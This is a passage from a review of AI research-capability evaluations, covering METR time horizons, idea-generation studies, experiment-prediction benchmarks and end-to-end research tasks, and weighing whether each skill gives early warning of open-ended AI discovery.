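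Multiplying the human time by the same factor may also not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been fast because difficulty barely rose over this range, but that cannot explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

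### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

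In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can hold if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. Designing evaluations is real research for METR, so this is one of the few dated records of a skill close to research judgement, though it is small and was graded by the staff of one organisation. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

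METR had been running out of hard tasks all year. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even an expanded set as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), writing from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the set's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. With so few tasks left that the model could fail, the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that range covers more than a year of progress. In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

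METR's tests of unreleased models ran into the same limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound on what the model could do. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

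Outside evaluators who run out of hard tasks end up depending on the company whose model they are evaluating. By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on information from Anthropic about Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the training contest and information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

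Measuring AI's effect on human work also became harder. METR had been comparing developers' speed with and without AI in randomised trials. In its progress report, METR calls that method unreliable because some developers declined to take part or held back work they expected AI to speed up. The raw results therefore probably understated the benefit.

### The order in the dated record

The table gives the dated results in sequence.

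| Date | Skill and test | Best result | Compared with people or the test's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Reproduction: CORE-Bench, hardest level | 21% of tasks | No human score |
| October 2024 | Research engineering: MLE-bench | Medals in 17% of competitions | Below the human medal standard in most |
| November 2024 | Research engineering: RE-Bench | Four times the human score at two hours | Passed people at two hours, behind at eight |
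| March 2025 | Long software tasks: METR | Horizon of about 50 minutes | Far from saturated |
| April 2025 | Replication: PaperBench, three papers | 27% | Below the human score of 41% |
| June 2025 | Replication: AutoExperiment | 36.5% with one function missing, 9.6% with two | No human score |
| December 2025 | Reproduction: CORE-Bench, hardest level | 95% after hand-checking | Saturated |
| January 2026 | Research engineering: MLE-bench | Medals in 56% of competitions | Reached the medal standard in just over half |
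| February 2026 | Long software tasks: METR | Horizon of about 12 hours | Nearly saturated |
| November 2026 | Evaluation design: METR | "Borderline above the bar" | None judged useful |

Agents beat experts at two-hour engineering problems a year before they could reliably rerun other people's code, even though rerunning code seems the simplest skill in the table. Reproduction and day-long software tasks then reached their limits within about two months of each other. Replication was still weak in mid-2025, and evaluation design was only borderline in late 2026. The record supports a rough division in which well-specified execution comes before judgement. There is little evidence that, within execution, agents progress from reproduction to replication to engineering.

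### How much the dates depend on the tests

The surprising gap between RE-Bench and CORE-Bench comes partly from their different standards for passing. An agent outperforms people on RE-Bench if it improves a score more than they do in the same time, but it saturates CORE-Bench only if it gets nearly every answer right on nearly every task. A stricter standard on one test can reverse the order in which agents pass the two, even if the models don't change. Time horizons also depend on the success rate required. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long and horizons double every four months, a developer who required 80% success would date the same ability about nine months later.

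Scaffolds and budgets changed along with the models. On AutoExperiment, GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks when Kim and colleagues ran it through a fixed series of steps, and 35.3% when it could choose its own next step and debug its code. They limited each run to 30 minutes and a dollar of model use, far less than developers now spend on difficult problems. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a separate set of tasks, which reduces the problem but means that its results measure the scaffold as well as the model. A date in the table shows when somebody first combined a capable model with suitable software and enough money, and the model may have had the ability earlier.

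Some scores may also reflect memorized training data. AutoExperiment uses published papers with public, well-documented code, and the competitions in MLE-bench have public discussions and solutions. A model could have seen both during training. Kim and colleagues removed the numerical results from the papers, but a model could still reproduce the original functions from its training data. METR keeps most of its tasks private to avoid this contamination. Contamination would make replication look easier than it is for a new paper, so models would appear to acquire the skill earlier than they really do. This matters for a precursor test because the target ability requires results that nobody has published.

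Even uncontaminated tasks are tidier than research. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks, however, so this evidence doesn't show execution stalling outside clean conditions. The performance gap between clean and messy conditions may still be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived the benchmark figures from models' general capability scores instead of measuring them on METR's tasks, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

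Better tests of long work would need human baselines, which take more hours of skilled work as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On their main set of software tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Suppose METR wanted completion times from three successful attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks, and half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours. It would need 120 attempts and 4,800 hours of skilled work, nearly twice the total for the original study. Estimating the times takes less work, but it adds error on long tasks, where the horizon is already most uncertain.

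The time one person would need may be the wrong measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month of software work usually splits into parts, so a group of agents might finish it without any of them having a month-long horizon. Cotra's colleague Tom therefore proposed measuring the calendar time a large human team would need. By that measure, many long projects would count as collections of shorter ones. Cotra's possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. If discoveries more often resemble that year than a large software project, models could improve steadily on longer software tasks for some time without showing how close they are to making a discovery.

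## Experiments on research ideas, hypotheses and experiment design

Proposing a hypothesis and planning an experiment that could settle it are harder to test than execution, because a program usually can't grade the answers. Researchers have instead asked experts to judge the AI's ideas, compared them with what human scientists did, or carried them out and looked at the results. These methods can give different results for the same ideas.

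### Ideas that experts judged on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a large blind comparison of ideas from experts and from an AI agent. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each, within ten days, for better ways of prompting language models. For each human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The agent read related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts distinguished the AI ideas from the human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

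Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether each idea came from an AI or a person. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Overall scores were almost the same (4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas). The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but not significantly.

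The human ideas were probably not the experts' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed with each other only a little more often than chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10).

The agent had trouble choosing among its own ideas. When one of the researchers picked from its list instead, the average overall score rose to 5.34. Generating more ideas didn't help much, because only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated on each topic were distinct.

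### The same ideas after months of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing who had written it. Twenty-four ideas came from the AI and 19 from experts. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

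| Score out of 10 | AI ideas: before | After | Change | Expert ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the expert ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas clearly lost their lead. It is less certain that they ended up worse. The expert ideas finished ahead on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when each project counted once. Counting each review separately made the experts' lead significant on every measure except novelty, but this is weaker evidence because several reviews concern the same project.

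Differences in how much people altered the ideas probably don't explain the result. Si and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, all to experimental details. In six AI projects, the researchers carrying them out replaced a proposed evaluation by people with automatic scoring, usually to save time and money, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions. Poorer work on the AI ideas could also explain the result, since researchers spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave both groups the same score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

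Luck may explain part of the fall. The AI ideas in the follow-up first scored 5.38 overall, compared with 4.85 for the agent's top-ranked ideas in the first study, and unusually high scores tend to drop when measured again. Even if luck caused that whole difference, it would account for only about half a point of the two-point fall.

The better explanation is that the two sets of reviewers had different information. Those who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while those who read the finished project could see weak comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely beat a simple prompt. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar problem using 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge given only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature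 didn't prevent this.

Executing ideas is a slow way to get a warning. The agent used a model from June 2024 and the results appeared in June 2025, so a developer relying on this test would have lost a year of lead time. The test also requires a lot of expert work. If project scores vary about as much as the idea scores did, reliably detecting the final 0.56-point difference in overall score would take roughly 70 projects from each source, or over 14,000 hours.

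AI agents could execute the ideas more cheaply, but a good idea might then fail because the agent executed it badly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of its own ideas for one training task to run, while GPT-5 got 42% of the same ideas to run.

### A narrow range of ideas

A model can write good individual proposals and still keep proposing the same kind of project. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted all the ideas by the gap they addressed and the kind of contribution they made.

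About 12% of the human ideas connected separate methods or bodies of research, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5% of human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models' ideas. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two mechanisms that others had confused. More reasoning increased the imbalance in both models that Chen and colleagues tested this way. Switching reasoning on raised the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that were about making connections from 50% to 71%.

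This comparison gives people one advantage, because their ideas came from published papers. The researchers had already tested these ideas and could revise them when an experiment failed, whereas the models had one attempt. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing finished ideas with first ones. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also no longer the strongest available.

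*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' proposals with the ideas that research communities pursued, and finds few matches. Two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level. Four models that may have seen the 2026 papers during training reached 14%, so knowing more recent work didn't close the gap. Proposals with no human counterpart trailed human papers by 15 points on execution, compared with 8 points for proposals that matched a human idea.

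An AI could score badly on tests of how closely its ideas resemble human research and still make important discoveries that nobody else would have attempted. Such resemblance is therefore a doubtful precursor. Variety of ideas matters more, because a large-scale search gains little from near-identical ones.

The balance between ideas and execution may also differ by field. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a comparison of AI-generated and human economics papers, attributes 71% of the difference in quality to the ideas and 29% to the execution. The gap in idea quality was 2.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.90 for execution. If this result holds up, generating good ideas is not an early skill for AI in economics, even when the ideas are judged on paper.

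### Inferring a hidden mechanism from data

A hypothesis is easier to score when the tester knows the right answer. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks with known answers across 14 scientific fields. For each task, they took a mechanism from a published paper, turned it into equations, and used the equations to generate outcomes for the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset. They also replaced field-specific terms so that an agent couldn't rely on remembering the paper. The agent analysed the data and explained in words how the outcomes arose.

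To score the explanation, a second model read it without seeing the data and predicted whether an outcome would rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changed. In a chemistry task, for example, it might predict how a higher concentration of a reactant affects the mix of products. An explanation scored well if it led to correct predictions for cases that the agent had never seen, regardless of its wording.

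The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, scored 65% on easy tasks and 51% on hard ones, where looking at one factor at a time gives mostly wrong answers. A correct description of the mechanism in words scored 88% on easy tasks and 83% on hard ones, so even a perfect verbal hypothesis would not score 100%. An explanation borrowed from a different task scored about 40%. Xie and colleagues report no scores for human scientists, so it is hard to say how good 51% is.

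Giving the agents summaries of patterns already present in the data raised their scores by ten points in a 40-task trial. Telling them to keep structured notes added only about two points. The agents had overlooked useful evidence before they formed a hypothesis, so a low score on this benchmark may reflect poor data analysis as well as weak theorising. The benchmark also didn't require them to decide which phenomenon was worth explaining or to collect new data. GPT-5.6 Sol has since been superseded, so judging current models would require running the benchmark again.

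### Designing an experiment

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, gave models the problem, related work and proposed method from each of 300 machine-learning papers and asked them to plan the experiments. GPT-5.2 scored each plan out of 30 by comparing it with the paper's own design. The average score was 14.8, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 18.6.

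The models were much better at deciding what kinds of experiments a paper needed than at choosing the datasets, comparison methods and measures of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.6 out of 5 for its supplementary analyses but 2.0 for its datasets. Web search didn't help most models, and lowered GPT-5.2's total from 18.2 to 16.8. Breaking the work into stages with specialised tools added about 1.6 points for the overall plan and 1.2 for the specific choices.

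These scores are a rough guide at best. A plan could lose marks for using a suitable dataset that the original study didn't use, and GPT-5.2 graded its own plans as well as the others. All the models date from 2025. Still, the weakness in choosing data matches the data problems in Kirgis and colleagues' two projects.

### Predicting the result before running the experiment

A researcher who can predict results can avoid wasting time on experiments that won't work. AI acquired this skill early in one area, social science. *Large language models can predict results social science experiments* reports a test of GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the resulting predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. It consistently overestimated the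 size of the effects.

Predicting results was harder in natural science. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% correctly without web access, and human experts answered about 20% correctly. But the experts could tell which results they could predict. Their accuracy was about 5% when they thought only an experiment could give the answer, and about 80% when they thought the answer was clearly predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the result.

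That difference matters for research judgement because a scientist has to decide when an experiment is worth running. The models would have looked level with the experts if judged on average accuracy alone. The strongest models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both have since been superseded, so current models may do better on either measure.

More recent tests cover machine learning, where experiments are cheaper to run. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks. Five models then estimated how much each change would affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual results (*R*² of 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, choosing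 the idea Claude rated highest would capture about 70% of the extra gain from choosing the best idea instead of an average one.

Every model underestimated the large changes. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement only about 60% as large as the real one, and the weakest model about 20%. This is a serious limitation for discovery, because researchers most need to recognise the ideas with unusually large effects. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's *R*² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. Half the changes were deliberate attempts to make the score worse, which may have made it easier to guess whether a change would help or hurt than in ordinary research.

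### Research judgement can improve with training and records

Access to past experiments makes a large difference to these predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments on building and running AI models, and found that giving models these records helped far more than having them reason more. Without the records, the correlation between Claude Opus 5's ranking of new experiments and the true ranking averaged 0.51 across five research settings. With records from the same setting, it rose to 0.77. In one setting, where they tested 13 models, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest model without them.

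Models can also learn to propose better experiments from predicted results. Training a model on real results normally requires running huge numbers of experiments, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated would cost over $16 million in one typical case. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, they instead had a second model predict the results, and rewarded the first for proposals with high predicted gains. They occasionally ran some of the top proposals and added the real results to the predictor's records. Without these additions, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

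On standard language models, proposals from the trained model, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.8-27B, produced more than twice the average improvement of GPT-6 Sol's. Training cut the share of its proposals that made things worse from 70% to 39%. GPT-6 Sol's share was 53%, or 30% when it could see 300 past experiments, so the trained model's proposals were not always less likely to make things worse. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training. After learning from pairs of ideas with known winners, models with only 8 billion parameters beat frontier models at picking the better idea in advance.

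These results weaken the argument that judgement must develop late because feedback on it is hard to get. Developers can create a substitute for that feedback if they have enough real results to keep it accurate. So far this works for choices that can eventually be scored, such as which change will most improve a language model. A model can't use it to judge whether improving that score is a worthwhile research question.

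### The scoring method changes the order

The table lists the main tests by the age of the strongest models in them. Of these models, only Claude Opus 5.5 is still current.

| Skill, as scored | Model | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting survey experiments | GPT-4 | About equal |
| Ideas rated on paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ahead on novelty, about equal overall |
| Ideas rated after execution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Behind, but not significantly |
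| Planning experiments | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No human score |
| Predicting natural-science experiments | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | Equal accuracy, but poor at knowing which predictions to trust |
| Inferring a mechanism | GPT-5.6 Sol | No human score |
| Predicting machine-learning experiments | Claude Opus 5.5 | No human score |

Suppose a developer in 2024 had treated idea generation as a precursor to open-ended discovery and set the alarm threshold at matching human experts. Ratings of the written ideas would have triggered the alarm that September. If open-ended discovery had to follow within twelve months for the alarm to count as correct, it would have been a false alarm, because experts were still rejecting agents' open-ended projects in 2026. Ratings after the ideas were carried out would have given no clear answer, because the AI ideas scored lower than the experts' ideas, but 43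 projects were too few to rule out a tie.

AI systems could therefore propose ideas that sound good early on, at least in research on prompting, but this skill gave little indication of when discovery would follow. The ability to propose ideas that work is closer to discovery and seems to come later, though there is little evidence on its timing. A useful precursor test would have to score ideas by their results, or by a prediction method that people regularly check against results.

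Such a test could still miss the skill if the evaluators lack a company's data. Large AI companies have private records of many past experiments, and the work by Wang and colleagues suggests that those records can matter more than the choice of model. Without them, an outside evaluator could see mediocre judgement from the same model that the company, with its records, is already using to choose experiments well.

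## Studies that measure separate skills and whole projects together

Skill tests can give warning of open-ended discovery only if models that pass them also do better on whole projects. Some researchers have checked this by testing the same models on separate skills and on whole projects. Others have trained a model on one research skill to see whether anything else improved.

### Question scores and project results in the same models

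Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, compared language models' performance on separate skills and on whole projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The experts who built their benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, started from research projects that interested them and divided these into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction or working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. They collected 1,125 questions with fixed answers, filling in templates from public data where they could and writing the rest by hand, especially those about laboratory work.

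The second half of the benchmark consists of eight projects, each linked to some of the scenarios. A model proposes hypotheses, which can be molecules, proteins or equations. A simulator or other program scores them, a fixed rule keeps the most promising, and the model uses the results to propose better ones. In six projects, the results broadly matched the question scores. The table shows four of these, followed by the two exceptions.

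| Skill in the questions | Question scores | Linked project | Project results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Strong | Finding the equations that govern a changing system | Better than PySR, a standard program for this |
| Molecular properties | Strong | Improving organic molecules | Strong |
| Reading crystal structure from X-ray patterns | Strong | Designing new crystals | Better than many specialised AI models |
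| Quantum and condensed-matter physics | Weak | Solving a model of interacting magnets | Most models no better than an evolutionary search program |
| Properties of metal complexes | Weak | Finding easily polarised complexes | Very fast |
| Single chemical reactions | Strong | Planning a synthesis with several steps | No better than older specialised software |

The metal-complex project is the more surprising exception. The models had to search 1.37 million transition-metal complexes, each a metal atom with other molecules or ions attached, for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. No model did well on the related questions, which covered properties such as the metal's oxidation state and how readily the complex gains electrons. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best complex within 100 proposals. The chance of finding it with 100 random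 picks is about 1 in 13,700.

Song and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need to know a complex's exact properties if it can tell which changes are likely to help. The simulator supplies the exact values, so the model can make up for the missing knowledge by searching. The choice and number of questions could also explain the result. The questions covered different properties from the one the model was trying to maximise in the project, and there were only 18 of them, in groups of ten and eight. A model that got three out of ten right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

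In the synthesis project, by contrast, GPT-5 got 85% on questions about retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients, but when the models had to plan a complete route, many of their plans contained invalid molecules or reactions. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning, planned better routes than GPT-5. The models could write valid molecules in the standard text notation, but they made more mistakes when the molecule was part of a longer route. Models doing Zhao's chains of sums also became less reliable at steps they could do when the work was longer.

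A developer who used the question scores as a warning would have missed the models' success with metal complexes and had a false alarm about synthesis routes. Song and colleagues argue that outstanding results on a project require proficiency in every scenario it draws on, but their metal-complex result counts against this. The question scores also poorly predicted which model would do best on the projects. No model led on all eight, but DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly lower than its rivals on the questions, finished in the top two in nearly every project where reasoning helped.

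In all eight projects, people chose the goal, the program that scored each proposal and the rule for keeping the best proposals, so the projects are closer to set problems than to open-ended discovery. Song and colleagues also used only one search strategy, and newer models have replaced every model they tested. Their results are good evidence that question scores only partly predict success at searching with a simulator. The researchers didn't test whether those scores predict the ability to choose a research question or to notice that the simulator is wrong.

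### High scores on the parts, few finished projects

Agents working without a simulator to guide the search have often done many parts of a project correctly and still failed to finish it. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2024. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with important scripts removed. It must design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The table shows the two models that did best on complete experiments, both using the OpenHands scaffold.

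| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design criteria met | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Parts of the implementation correct | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Code ran and gave the expected output | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| Conclusion correct | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Everything correct and the code ran | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The best scores on design and implementation were between 20% and 35%, but at most 0.5% of experiments were complete and executable. Some of this gap arises because the design and implementation scores give partial credit and the completion rate does not. An agent could get a third of the parts right on every task without finishing any task.

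The score for complete experiments was also too low to distinguish the models. Kon and colleagues ran the code for 420 of o3-mini's tasks and 235 of Claude's, so 0.5% and 0.4% correspond to about two successes and one. Claude was much better at writing code that worked, but this made no visible difference to its score for complete experiments. When almost every project fails, scores on the parts can show progress that whole-project scores don't show. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

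AstaBench, a collection of science benchmarks from the research institute Ai2, has more recent results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse the harder version of its end-to-end research tasks in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*. Each of the 40 test tasks gives the agent a hypothesis about AI or language processing and the comparisons and measurements needed to test it. The agent must deliver a report, the code and the experimental files. A language model checks these against a list of 8 to 17 required items, such as a working baseline or a statistical test.

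On 4 September 2026, the leading system was Qiushi Engine, which Li and colleagues built themselves. It scored 81.6% running on a DeepSeek model. An Ai2 agent using Claude Opus 4.7 came next with 65.5%, and the same kind of agent scored 38.8% with GPT-5.5. A program that made up its research scored 25%, so a system with a low score on this test may have done no research.

Despite its high average, Qiushi Engine met every requirement in only four of the 40 tasks (10%). Earlier agents had averaged up to about 70% and completed at most 3% of tasks. These figures are close to what independent errors would produce. With an average of 12.7 requirements per task and an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, an agent would complete about 8% of tasks. The actual errors were not independent, however. In one task, six requirements failed together because the system couldn't access GPT-3.5 and Llama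 2, which the task required.

Another eight tasks were only one item short. Meeting those eight items would have tripled the number of tasks Qiushi Engine completed but raised its average score by less than two percentage points, so someone following the average could easily miss the change. The most common omissions, in 16 tasks, were repeated runs and statistical tests. Li and colleagues think the system often used up its steps on the main experiment before it reached these checks, so more steps might be enough for it to complete many more tasks.

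The lead over the Ai2 agents is hard to interpret because Qiushi Engine used its own tools and a person chose its mode for each task. The required items also measure only whether the agent did the specified work, with no credit for a new or important finding, so even a perfect score would leave much of what open-ended discovery requires untested.

### Taking away the instructions

Agents can also seem better at research than they are because people have already planned the work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, measured this effect by giving agents the same 60 projects from 11 fields with different amounts of help. In one project, the agent has to predict how a two-dimensional system changes over time. The first version gives the equation and a procedure for solving it. The second gives only the type of equation and some suitable methods. The third gives the data and the goal,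 and the agent has to work out the rest. The required output and the scoring stay the same.

Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average score fell from 50.9 with the full procedure to 29.1 with only the method and 26.6 with neither, so most of the drop came from removing the procedure. The strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, scored 49.6 with only the method and 51.6 with neither. Adding irrelevant information to the version with neither barely changed the average.

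Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle more with turning a method into a working procedure than with choosing the method. This complicates the idea that execution comes first and judgement later, because working out a procedure involves some of both. Alternatively, agents may have made little use of the method when they had it. They may have earned most of their remaining points on parts of the project that didn't depend on it, in which case taking it away would barely lower their scores.

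The large first drop matters more for a precursor test. Rerunning a published study from its code resembles the first version of these projects, so success could greatly overstate what an agent can do alone. Rebuilding a study from a short description is more like the second version, where average scores were already close to those of agents working without a method.

In all these projects, people still decided what the agent should find out. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) leaves more of that decision to the agent. It provides a neutral goal and data from a published study, and the agent decides what claims the data support. A language model scores the claims, giving credit only for analyses the agent carried out. Four scaffolds running the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored between 58 and 60 out of 100, with no reliable difference between them.

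Although the totals were similar, scores differed widely between skills. The agents earned 78% to 81% of the points for evidence that others could trace and 83% to 87% for novelty. They earned only 11% to 16% for testing other explanations and 9% to 14% for checking whether a result held up when the data or analysis changed. They produced new claims and recorded their work well, but rarely did the tests that would show whether the claims were true. A developer who treated novel claims as a precursor would have been warned early, when the agents could not yet establish a discovery.

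These results come from one run per task with a fairly weak model whose reasoning was switched off, so stronger models may check their work better. But on AstaBench, where Qiushi Engine used a different model and had an explicit list of what to test, it still most often omitted the same kind of work. Skipped checks may be a better sign of how far agents are from discovery than the number or novelty of their ideas.

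### Improving a method and designing a new one

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) tested whether an agent that can improve someone else's method also does well at inventing its own. The study used Scientist World, a set of 1,000 AI papers that agents converted into runnable research tasks. These agents rebuilt each paper's method, compared its results with the published ones and wrote a program to score new methods. No person reviewed the finished tasks.

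Lu and colleagues then tested frontier models on ten of the cheaper tasks. In one mode, the model received the paper's method and tried to improve it. In the other, it received only the problem and had to design a method from scratch. Claude Fable 5 was the best at improving methods, while Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 took the top two places at designing them, followed by GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights. A model's rank in one mode only loosely predicted its rank in the other, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are related but distinct.

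Ten tasks are too few to show that the two modes measure separate abilities, because random variation also makes rankings disagree. Suppose both modes measured the same ability, but repeating either test on new tasks gave scores that correlated only 0.6 with the first set. Scores from the two modes would then also correlate at about 0.6. To show that the abilities are separate, researchers would need to repeat each mode and find that scores correlate more strongly within a mode than between modes.

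The models beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts to improve it and 74% of attempts to design a new one. This doesn't mean that they surpassed human researchers at research in general. Lu and colleagues selected papers whose main contribution was a measurable improvement and whose experiments needed few resources. The agents that built the tasks could also make the experiments smaller, and the paper's method may not have been the best choice for the smaller version. The models could test their work against part of the scoring data as they went. A win could still be a discovery, but the model hadn't chosen the problem or decided what would count as progress.

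Computing time and the number of steps each accounted for no more than 2% of the variation in scores. A language model rated research quality without seeing the scores, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with them. This isn't clear evidence that good research habits lead to good results, because the ratings partly measured success. They included how far the method had moved the metric and whether the idea had worked.

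### Training a model on one research skill

Comparing scores can't show whether one skill helps to produce another. Training a model on replication alone and then testing its other research skills would be more informative. Falck, Sabri and colleagues did part of this experiment in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026).

Replica is a set of 310 tasks made from 100 papers. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to recreate the figure, using a small share of one graphics processor. The original experiment is often too large for this, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim. A judge model scores the attempt on the figure, the experiment behind it, how well it supports the claim, the use of computing time, and scientific integrity.

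Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, an agent built on the fairly small model Qwen3.6-27B. Faraday decides what to do and can give coding work to the much larger GPT-5.5. They trained it on machine-learning papers and tested it on papers that applied AI to other sciences. Before training, it was the weakest agent they tested. Afterwards, it outperformed both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the test tasks, so the replication skills it learned carried over to fields it hadn't practised in.

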